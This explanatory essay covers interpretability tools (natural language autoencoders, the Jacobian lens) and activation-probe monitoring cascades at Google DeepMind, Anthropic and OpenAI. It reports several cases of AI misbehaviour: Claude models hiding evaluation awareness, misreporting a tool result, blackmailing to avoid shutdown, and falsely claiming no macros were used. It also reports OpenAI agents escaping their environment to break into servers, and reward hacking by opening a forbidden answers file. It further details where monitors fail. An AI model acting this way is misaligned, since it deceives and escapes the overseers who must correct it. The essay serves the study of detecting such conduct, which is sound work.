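A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description of a few hundred tokens. The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to reproduce the activation. If h is the original activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, training makes this quantity as small as possible on average:

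loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average loss) / (average loss when always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives a loss of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Anthropic's finished NLAs reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

Training corrects the reconstructor's output directly, because the original activation is known, while the verbalizer learns by trial and error. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like the one that gave the closest reconstruction.

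This procedure doesn't guarantee that a description is true, because the loss compares two lists of numbers and doesn't depend on what the text means. The two models could learn a private code in which "cheese" stands for deception, and the loss would be just as low. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE went up.

The team addressed this by first teaching both models a style. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to write such guesses from activations, and the reconstructor learned to reconstruct the activations from the guesses. Together they reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 before joint training began. A penalty then discouraged the verbalizer from drifting too far. The readable English therefore comes from Claude's guesses, and only the joint training ties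 it more closely to the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained a private code by rewriting them. Shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly. If the reconstructor had relied on hidden signals in the wording, these changes should have destroyed those signals. The test makes a private code unlikely, but the descriptions could still be false without one.

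### Findings from the Opus 4.6 audit

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case the user mentioned vodka, but the NLA descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian well before that word. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

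In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions of its activations indicated that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and they mentioned deception only at the token where it misreported the tool's result. The team concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the finding that it had worked out the answer beforehand.

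The audit's most important use of NLAs was to look for evaluation awareness that the model did not express. The team took 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of ability, and picked 50 random tokens from each response. If the description of any of those tokens referred to a test, a grading model marked the whole response as aware. Measured this way, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never said it was being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% on real conversations whose users had allowed training on them.

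Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. They steered the model toward or away from representing its situation as a test on six evaluations, and measured awareness rose or fell accordingly on all six. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. Measured awareness stayed level or dropped on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

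These checks support comparisons between evaluations better than they support the percentages themselves. A grader that wrongly flagged one description in 200 would flag about 22% of responses, because each response has 50 descriptions that could be flagged. The grader probably makes fewer errors than that on real conversations, where the rates are low, but it might make more on benchmark questions. The measure can also miss awareness, as in the blackmail scenario, where the NLA detected it less often than the model said outright that it was being tested.

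Some descriptions mention SWE-bench by name, which is a further problem because the verbalizer is itself a Claude model that may know the benchmark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could draw conclusions that the activation does not contain. It receives one activation and not the whole conversation, which limits such inferences but doesn't rule them out.

### Twelve percent without the training data

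To compare NLAs with other tools, the team returned to the Claude model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no knowledge of the original experiment. The auditor succeeded if it established that the model knew that its odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, exploited known biases of reward models.

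Without the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts, while agents with other tools, including a sparse autoencoder, succeeded in less than 3%. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, ran the NLA over the answer and found a description of the chocolate as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for why the model added it.

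This is progress over the 2025 experiment, in which all the successful teams had the training data. But even with an NLA, the agents failed in at least 85% of attempts. If a company ran ten independent audits, each with a 12% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 72% of the time. The company would then have to pick out the correct report from up to nine wrong ones.

The test was also easier than a real audit. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model included individual habits but not the motive. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had been trained on the documents that planted the motive,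 though the verbalizer's own training included none of them. Copying the suspect model is a sensible way to audit a commercial model, but it leaves unclear how much of the description came from the activation and how much from what the verbalizer retained from those documents.

When the auditor could search only the part of the training data that contained the planted documents, it usually found them almost immediately, and the NLA did not help.

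### Invented details

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description referred to a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. The team had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and check them against the text, which led to three rules of thumb:

- Claims about the general theme are more often true than claims about names, quotations and other details.
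- A claim that recurs in the descriptions of neighboring tokens is more likely to be true.
- Deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though this is too noisy to settle any single case.

All three rules concern claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. An auditor is mostly interested in claims such as "the model suspects a trick", which can't be checked that way. The rules may also apply to those claims, but the experiment can't show that. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training, so the descriptions did not become more accurate as reconstruction improved.

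An outside experiment gives a stronger reason for doubt. Researchers trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed the initial guesses, written by Claude, that the verbalizer learned to imitate. When they added a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to every guess, the joint training removed it within 100 steps because it carried no information about the activation. But when they asked Claude to make the guesses false, the joint training did not correct them.

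| Initial guesses | FVE after training | Claims judged true of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

An NLA can therefore reconstruct activations almost equally well from descriptions that are nearly all wrong. One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the final token correctly, and that token carries much of the information the reconstructor needs. The reconstructor may also learn to decode false claims because they vary with the text in a regular way.

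The experiment used a small, older model and little training data. The same researchers put the accuracy of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA much higher, at 64% for claims about theme and 24% for details. But its FVE was lower than that of their own NLAs, which again suggests that how well an NLA reconstructs activations is a poor guide to whether its claims are true.

Anthropic's team advises auditors to use NLAs to suggest explanations, then confirm them by other means. The Russian case is a good example of this, because the faulty training examples are evidence that doesn't depend on the NLA. The team has no such confirmation for most of the findings on unspoken awareness.

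A causal test helps somewhat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the results. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 received hidden instructions that even numbers earned a reward, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked merely by making the words of the answer more likely. However, the behavior was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through the public version of Opus 4.6.

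NLAs also require a lot of compute because they generate hundreds of tokens for each activation. Running one on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, so an auditor has to choose which tokens to examine.

### How the Jacobian lens makes a list of words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) wanted to find out what a model is in a position to say, whether or not it says it. Their lens uses a Jacobian, which is a table of derivatives. Each derivative measures how much one number in the final layer would change if one number in a middle-layer activation changed slightly.

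The effect depends on the prompt. A representation of a spider raises the word "eight" when the question is about legs, but it has no such effect in a story about a cellar. The researchers therefore average the Jacobian over 1,000 prompts, over all tokens t, and over the same or any later token t′:

J = average of ∂(final activation at t′) / ∂(middle-layer activation at t)

To read an activation h, they compute

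word scores = U × (J × h)

where U is the table with which the model itself turns its final activation into a score for every token. They also rescale J × h before applying U.

Suppose a single number in the activation represents spiders. The table uses invented values to show how much the scores of two words would rise if that number rose by 1.

| Prompt | Effect on "spider" | Effect on "eight" |
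|---|---|---|
| Asks which animal spins webs | 4 | 0 |
| Asks how many legs the animal has | 1 | 4 |
| Describes a cellar | 2 | 0 |
| Lists things people fear | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

If the number is 3 in a new text, the lens gives "spider" a score of 6 and "eight" a score of 3. Without the averaging, "eight" would score higher on the question about legs, because the scores would reflect how the model uses the concept in that sentence. Averaging gives the higher score to the word that the concept tends to produce across contexts. A real activation has thousands of numbers, and the lens adds up their contributions.

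An older method, the logit lens, applies U directly to the middle-layer activation, as if every layer used the same coordinates. It works well near the end of the model and poorly in earlier layers. The Jacobian lens corrects for the change of coordinates without a separate training run. Once J has been computed, the method takes one multiplication per layer.

Each word in the vocabulary has a direction in activation space. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that can be made by combining a small number of these directions, usually at most 25. The J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variance in any layer.

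### Changing a thought between question and answer

When Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the directions for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, this kind of swap produced the answer that matched the swapped-in word in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on Haiku 4.5.

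The direction for "spider" might include some of the answer "eight", so the team checked this by also swapping the answers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs.

Another concern is circularity, since the researchers had selected these directions for their effect on output. To address this, they built representations of the intermediate concepts from average activations, without using the lens, and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside held only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the concept's J-space values fixed. This is the paper's best evidence that the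 J-space does something special, because an arbitrary part of the representation that small should have had little effect.

Other experiments tested which tasks depend on the J-space. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at every token hardly affected sentiment judgments or multiple-choice answers, but performance in summarizing, translating and multi-step reasoning fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance in mathematics fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it then had less to hold internally.

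### The theory of the global workspace

The paper's title refers to a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, the brain has many specialized processors that work in parallel, mostly without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. A person can then report it, reason with it and apply it to an unfamiliar task. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, with Jean-Pierre Changeux, developed a version in which neurons with long connections across the brain form the workspace.

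The theory concerns access consciousness, meaning that information is available for report and reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether there is also something it feels like to have the information, which is a separate and disputed question. They compared the J-space with several of the theory's predictions.

| Prediction | Evidence in Claude | Difference from the brain |
|---|---|---|
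| Many processes read the same content | Exchanging "France" for "China" changes the answers about its capital, language and continent | Information passes once through the layers, without loops |
| The workspace holds little at a time | About six unrelated words from a list, one or two in any single layer | Most estimates for human working memory are three or four items |
| Entry is all or nothing | An artificial blend of two country names settles on one of them about a third of the way through the model | Competition between contents may be weaker |

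The evidence for wide reading is more mixed than the France example suggests. In 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first in 76 cases, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

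In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary Anthropic invited, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the finding a landmark because it gives their theory a testable mechanism. They had earlier set two conditions for a conscious machine: global availability of information and self-monitoring. They think the J-space meets the first and shows preliminary signs of the second. Their praise carries weight because they know the theory well, though they also have a stake in its success.

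Dehaene and Naccache objected that an early draft hadn't shown the sudden, competitive entry that they call ignition, and that its estimate of 25 active concepts was far above human capacity. Anthropic's team then added the blended-name and word-list experiments. Dehaene and Naccache accept that these point to a system with limited capacity, but not yet that its limits resemble ours. Asking the model to hold a concept in mind while it did arithmetic made its performance only moderately worse, whereas people show a marked bottleneck.

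They also point out that the brain's workspace keeps itself active through loops, while a transformer processes each token in one pass and only reacts to input. Recurrent processing theory, a rival account, would rule out consciousness in a transformer for this reason alone. Gurnee and colleagues reply that successive layers may serve the same function as repeated loops, and that the model can take its own written words as input. That could make the two systems similar in function, but it wouldn't be enough if consciousness requires physical loops.

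The division between flexible and automatic tasks is another difficulty. The paper suggests that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space, but that would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition. The Spanish experiment avoids this problem because anyone would have called continuing a text routine before seeing the result. Other tasks are harder to classify. Removing the J-space harmed answers to trivia questions but not to multiple-choice questions about facts, and it isn't obvious that trivia takes more deliberate thought.

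When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5 normally uses the language of experience. With part of the J-space removed, its reports became detached and mechanical, as did its descriptions of other people's experiences. The J-space therefore contributes to how the model writes about experience, but the result reveals little about whether the model has any. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the work, concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

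### The lens as an auditing tool

Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on the scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 can blackmail an executive to avoid shutdown. While the model was still reading the emails, the lens listed "leverage" and "blackmail", along with "fake" and "fictional". When the team removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional", the model said that it was in a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. This agrees with the earlier steering results for Sonnet 4.5.

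When applied to the model that exploits reward models, the lens listed "reward" and "bias" at the start of answers, even to simple questions such as 17 times 23. It listed neither word for a version without the hidden goal, and the logit lens did not find them. The researchers knew which words to look for, which made this easier than discovering an unknown motive. But collecting word lists from a large number of conversations takes far less compute than generating an NLA's paragraphs, which would be impractical at that scale.

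The lens can only name concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack hidden in text that the model reads, comes out as two separate words. The lens also doesn't show how the words are related, so "user", "lie" and "suspect" could describe a model that suspects a lie or one that is planning to tell it. A habit that training has made automatic might never enter the J-space, and monitoring the J-space would then miss it.

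The team also used the theory to design a training method. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles that fitted the situation. Although nobody asked it to reflect in later tests, its average dishonesty score when reporting on fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 is worst. Removing the directions for ethical words brought the score back to 0.22. On a second test of deception, a similar removal reversed only part of the improvement. The method's success gives the theory some support, whether or not the comparison with the brain is right.

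### The R-lens and the J++ lens

Later versions addressed a flaw in the original lens, which gives every token position equal weight in its average even though some positions produce very noisy derivatives. If a concept raises a word's score by 2 at four positions and a noisy fifth position gives −18, the average is −2, and the lens would rank the word low when it should rank it high.

The R-lens aims to read early layers more faithfully by computing the derivatives with layerwise relevance propagation, a technique for tracing an output back through a network. The J++ lens does the same and adds two steps. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that it sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the noisy clusters. It then filters out spurious words. The result is still one table per layer,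 so it can replace the original lens directly. In their tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, though they present the work as preliminary.

The corrections matter most for interpreting the original lens's failures. It gave mostly meaningless words in the first third of the model, and the 2026 paper could not establish whether the workspace was absent there or the lens was too crude to read it. Noise is less likely to explain the successful swaps, since a badly estimated direction should usually make a swap fail.

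### A question about minds and a need for audits

The research behind the workspace paper began with a question about minds. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says that the work of Dehaene, Naccache and Changeux "inspired much of our work". The researchers started with neuroscientists' criterion for conscious access, which is whether a subject can report something, and then tested the other predictions of global workspace theory. A team that only wanted an auditing tool would have had little reason to measure how many animal names fit in the J-space. In Stokes's terms, much of this is close to Bohr's kind of research, though the sections on blackmail and training also give it a practical use.

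NLAs grew out of a need in auditing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that auditors of a new model often have only vague ideas about why it did something, so they can't specify what a probe should detect. NLAs suit this situation because they describe whatever is in the activation. The Anthropic team tested the method early on with models that had planted bad goals, and applied it to Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview before publishing the paper. Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, and Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed one in 2023.

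The NLA research benefited more from access to unreleased models. The switch into Russian occurred in early versions of Opus 4.6 that customers never used, and only someone with the training data could have confirmed the cause. In Mythos Preview's training, the team found a case in which the model broke a rule against using macros and added a line claiming it had used none. The NLA described the line as a way to mislead a grader. Outsiders could not have seen the transcript or the activations.

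The main lens experiments used Claude models already on sale, so the researchers needed the models' weights but not early access. However, access to the unreleased base version of a Claude model, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant, allowed a useful comparison. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, the lens listed "unsafe" and "dangerous" for the finished model before the user had asked for anything. For the base version, it listed words such as "pain" and "now". This suggests that later training teaches the model to react as the assistant while it is still reading. The method can also be used without access to Claude's weights. *JLence*, an independent reproduction, runs it on open Qwen and Gemma models on a single Apple computer.

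## Activation probes in deployed monitoring

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all use activation probes to monitor their models. A probe checks for one fixed thing, such as whether a request concerns a cyberattack, and is cheap enough to run on every token. Running a natural language autoencoder on all of a company's traffic would cost too much.

### From activations to an alarm

The sarcasm probe described earlier took its direction from the difference between two averages. Companies usually let training choose the direction. For a text of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, all from the same layer, the standard linear probe computes

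score = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ) / n + b

and turns the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 3 gives 0.95, and a score of −3 gives 0.05. To train the probe, researchers collect texts that people have labeled harmful or harmless, run the model on them and save the activations. They then adjust w and b, but not the model's own weights, to minimize the average loss. The loss is −log p for a harmful text and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. For example, a harmful text with a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05, while one with a probability of 0.05 has a loss of 3.

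The probe adds little computation because the model already computes its activations to answer the user, so the only extra work is multiplying them by w. If an activation has 5,000 numbers, the probe needs 5,000 multiplications per token. A model that uses 100 billion weights performs roughly 100 billion multiplications for the same token, or 20 million times as many.

The obvious alternative to probes is to have a second language model read every conversation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this could double the cost if the second model is about as capable as the first. They estimate that their probes, which are more complicated than linear ones, cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

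### Rare misuse and false alarms

Very few sessions involve misuse, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. If 100 of 1,000,000 sessions involve misuse, a detector that catches 93% of them (its recall) and wrongly flags 5.5% of the others would produce 93 correct alerts and about 55,000 false alarms.

| | Bad sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 93 | About 55,000 |
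| Passed | 7 | About 944,900 |

About one flag in 590 is correct. A company that blocked every flagged session would interrupt 55,000 innocent users to stop 93 bad sessions. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5.5% to about 0.009%.

The practical solution is to have a second reviewer, usually a language model, read only the flagged sessions. It then reads about 5.5% as much as it would without the probe. If it recognizes 90% of the bad sessions it reads and wrongly confirms 0.1% of the harmless ones, about 84 bad sessions and 55 harmless ones remain, few enough for people to check. This assumes that the probe and the reviewer make unrelated mistakes. But both may wrongly flag a harmless session that resembles an attack, so the real result would be somewhat worse.

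Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. The reviewer never sees the seven bad sessions that the probe passed, so the first stage should be sensitive, even if it raises many false alarms.

### Gemini and the million-token prompt

Google DeepMind built its probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones because security professionals ask similar questions for good reasons, and ordinary programmers often ask somewhat similar ones. Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash and report that the findings informed Google's use of probes in public versions of Gemini.

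To set the probe's alarm threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, citing the rarity of attacks. This weighting also suits a company whose customers dislike having harmless requests blocked.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, enough for several codebases, and the standard probe averages its scores over all of them. If a harmful request takes up 100 tokens that score 4 each, and the remaining 999,900 tokens are ordinary code that scores −2 each, the average is −1.9994, almost the same as for the code alone. The averaging probe missed 99.13% of the harmful requests that researchers placed among large amounts of code.

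Using the highest-scoring token instead has the opposite problem, because long prompts can set off false alarms. If each token in a harmless million-token prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, the prompt has a 63% chance of setting off an alarm.

The team chose a compromise design for further experiments. It slides a ten-token window along the text, calculates a weighted average within each window, and keeps the highest result. Training determines which tokens count most. In the example, a window inside the harmful request scores 4 no matter how much code surrounds it. A single odd token has less effect because its neighbors usually lower the average.

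| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error on all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Probe using only the highest-scoring tokens | 0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Probe with ten-token windows | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe (a weighted average over the whole text) trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
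| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The windowed probe was trained only on short texts. Training on long prompts gave a slightly lower error but cost 22 times as much, because the saved activations did not fit in the chips' memory.

The paper states that the best probes perform comparably to Gemini 2.5 Flash at a small fraction of the cost. This fits the data better than its claim elsewhere that a variant of the windowed probe outperformed every language model the team tried. In the paper's table, that variant has an error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash, though the uncertainty in these figures is large.

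Combining the probe with Flash produced fewer errors than using either alone. The probe classified the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Flash. The team also reports that a cascade like this can outperform Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the running cost.

### Anthropic's search for savings

Anthropic started with accurate but expensive detectors and added probes to reduce the cost. Its Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version increased computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the added cost and the refusals limited where the company could use it.

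The team then built a classifier that reads Claude's reply together with the user's request, since a reply can look innocent by itself. It gave better protection but used about 50% more compute than the earlier system. To reduce this, the researchers had a smaller language model screen every exchange first and pass on roughly 10% to the main classifier. The smaller model used about a third as much compute per exchange, but because it read every exchange, it accounted for about 77% of the total.

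A linear probe avoids most of that computation. In the final system, a probe screens every exchange, and a second stage combines a probe's score with a language model's. The system needed over 40 times less computing power than the single large classifier and 8 times less than the cascade of two language models. Cunningham and colleagues report that it was also the most robust system they tested.

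The new version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 exchanges in a million, compared with 3,800 for the earlier version. The new figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which a system judges real conversations without acting on them. This figure includes any correct flags, so it isn't a false-alarm rate.

Unlike Google DeepMind's probe, Anthropic's must judge a reply while Claude is still writing it. This is difficult because the training labels apply to whole exchanges, and a reply labeled harmful may begin with several harmless paragraphs. If training treated every token in such a reply as harmful, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings. The researchers therefore used a loss that gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the label. They also averaged the scores over a sliding window so that a single accidentally high score cannot set off an alarm.

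*AI safety at the frontier*, a review of papers from January 2026, notes that Anthropic's probes read activations from all the model's layers, while Google DeepMind's read a single middle layer and process only the user's input. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (TIME, November 2026) that Anthropic already uses probes to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user.

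### OpenAI's four layers

Google DeepMind and Anthropic designed these probes to catch users who misuse a model, while OpenAI uses probes to look for misbehavior by the model itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation left their isolated environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitors for this kind of behavior weren't running on those evaluations.

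By August, SecurityWeek was reporting that OpenAI had classifiers inspecting a model's internal activity at every token it produced. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert was false, they had to pause the activity. OpenAI described the expanded system in a post on October 29, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* and Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report, summarize. It has four layers, which OpenAI numbers from zero:

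- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI sets to catch as much as possible at the price of false alarms.
- Layer 1 is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and use of tools.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the agent's full history and run code to check the evidence.
- Layer 3, for sensitive work, compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

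OpenAI also sends Layer 1 a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. Diario TI explains that the company is still evaluating whether the probes can detect forms of misbehavior it has not seen before. In the earlier example of a million sessions, the random sample would add about 47,000 sessions to the 55,000 that the probe flagged, nearly doubling the reviewer's work.

The sample is better at finding repeated misbehavior than single acts. If the probes completely miss a new kind of misbehavior, the sample has a 64% chance of including at least one of 20 instances. It has only a 5% chance of including any one instance, so a single disastrous act would probably go unexamined.

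Two high-stakes kinds of activity skip the probes and go directly to Layer 1, where a language model reviews them. These are OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, and all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this routing to the sensitivity of the probes.

This makes OpenAI's two reported successes hard to credit to interpretability. When OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new monitors running, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their environment and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, and Diario TI notes that it has published no independent validation. The replay tested the whole system, so Layer 1 might have caught the agents without the probes.

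The other success was a real case in September, when monitors took 15 minutes to detect that a model in training had reached the internet. If training runs were already monitored without the probes at that point, the probes did not contribute to the detection.

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, and that good monitoring depends on how reliably monitors can detect problems from a model's reasoning and actions. This agrees with OpenAI's view a year earlier that reading a model's written reasoning had been more immediately useful than mechanistic interpretability.

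### What cheap monitoring is worth

If a company that sells access to models spends $100 million a year running them, a monitor with a 23% overhead costs it $23 million. A classifier that costs 50% more would cost about $35 million, and a monitor that costs a fortieth as much as that classifier would cost less than $1 million. These figures are approximate because Anthropic's ratios come from systems that guarded different models, but the saving is clearly large. Fewer false alarms also mean that the monitor interrupts the legitimate work of fewer customers.

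Cheap monitors also benefit safety, because a company can run them on all of its traffic and on models that earn little money. It would be tempted to limit an expensive monitor to the most worrying cases. Probes therefore mostly serve commercial and safety goals together, but the two can conflict over where to set the alarm, since a more sensitive setting catches more misuse but also annoys more customers.

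A market for such tools already exists outside the three companies. Goodfire, the startup where Cammarata works, has close ties to the companies' research teams. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, according to Goodfire's 2024 announcement of its first $7 million in funding.

Anthropic invested in Goodfire's next round, of $50 million, in April 2025. In Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), Dario Amodei says Anthropic considers mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for turning opaque networks into understandable, steerable systems. Anthropic contributed only $1 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese report that relays The Information. At 2% of the round, this was more an endorsement than a serious financial bet, and it was Anthropic's first direct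 investment in another startup.

Investors put another $150 million into Goodfire in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to the text of Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), although the headline gives $125 million. That summer, while OpenAI was investigating its safety incidents, a senior manager there proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. IT之家 reports that Goodfire's management declined because it thought selling to several AI developers might be worth more in the long run. The researchers Goodfire is placing inside OpenAI use Goodfire's platform and pass most of their findings to OpenAI's researchers.

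Goodfire sells a platform called Silico in versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision, and its research also promotes its products. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means earning a reward by cheating at a task. The researchers trained probes on this signal and present them as a way to detect cheating in real time and at scale. Events at OpenAI that summer had made it an obvious customer for such a product.

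Some of this money is for work other than safety. Goodfire also studies scientific models with partners such as the Mayo Clinic, and it found a new class of markers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a model trained on epigenetic data, which record chemical changes that affect how genes work. Its valuation therefore doesn't measure how much AI developers would pay for monitoring alone.

### Old statistics and new science

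Most of the methods in these monitors are older than the companies' interpretability programs. A linear probe is logistic regression, a standard statistical method, applied to activations. Kramár and colleagues trace cascades to 2001 work by Viola and Jones, and they trace the practice of taking the highest score among small windows to earlier text classifiers.

The probe began as a tool for understanding neural networks. Alain and Bengio introduced it in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), attaching small classifiers to the layers of image networks to see what information each layer made available. In one case, the probes helped diagnose a badly placed connection that skipped part of a network. This was basic research with a practical use in mind, but it did not require features, dictionaries or circuits.

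Alain and Bengio also wondered what would happen if a probe's results influenced training, which they described as "feeding a strange kind of signal back to the model." Goodfire tried something similar in 2026. According to Booth, its researchers gave models math puzzles and a file of answers, and told the models not to open the file. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, and the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire added a penalty based on a probe for reward hacking and claims that this sharply reduced cheating. It has tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest ones. A probe that influences training is no longer an independent measure of the result, so someone has to check for cheating in another way.

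Years of basic research in mechanistic interpretability contributed to these probes less through theory than through researchers who knew how to work with activations and had already tried a more ambitious method. Hoagy Cunningham, a first author of Anthropic's paper, helped introduce sparse autoencoders for language models. Neel Nanda is an author of the Gemini paper, and his team had earlier found that simple probes detected harmful requests better than feature dictionaries did. An engineer with access to the activations could have built a similar probe without that history, though perhaps later and with less confidence that a simple probe was enough.

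Google DeepMind's experiments give further evidence that better probes don't require a better understanding of the model. The team used AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests many variants of a program, to search for new probe designs. The search selected designs only by how well they worked. One of them had an error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from the 2.64% of the design the researchers had selected.

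*Rogue AI agents*, a forum post about monitoring, repeats the common criticism that interpreting something inside a model doesn't show that interpretability improves safety more than studying behavior would. Anthropic's results with probes partly address this criticism. A probe combined with a language model that read the text did better than either alone, so the activations contained information that the language model had missed. This supports using activations, but not the stronger claim that researchers must understand them.

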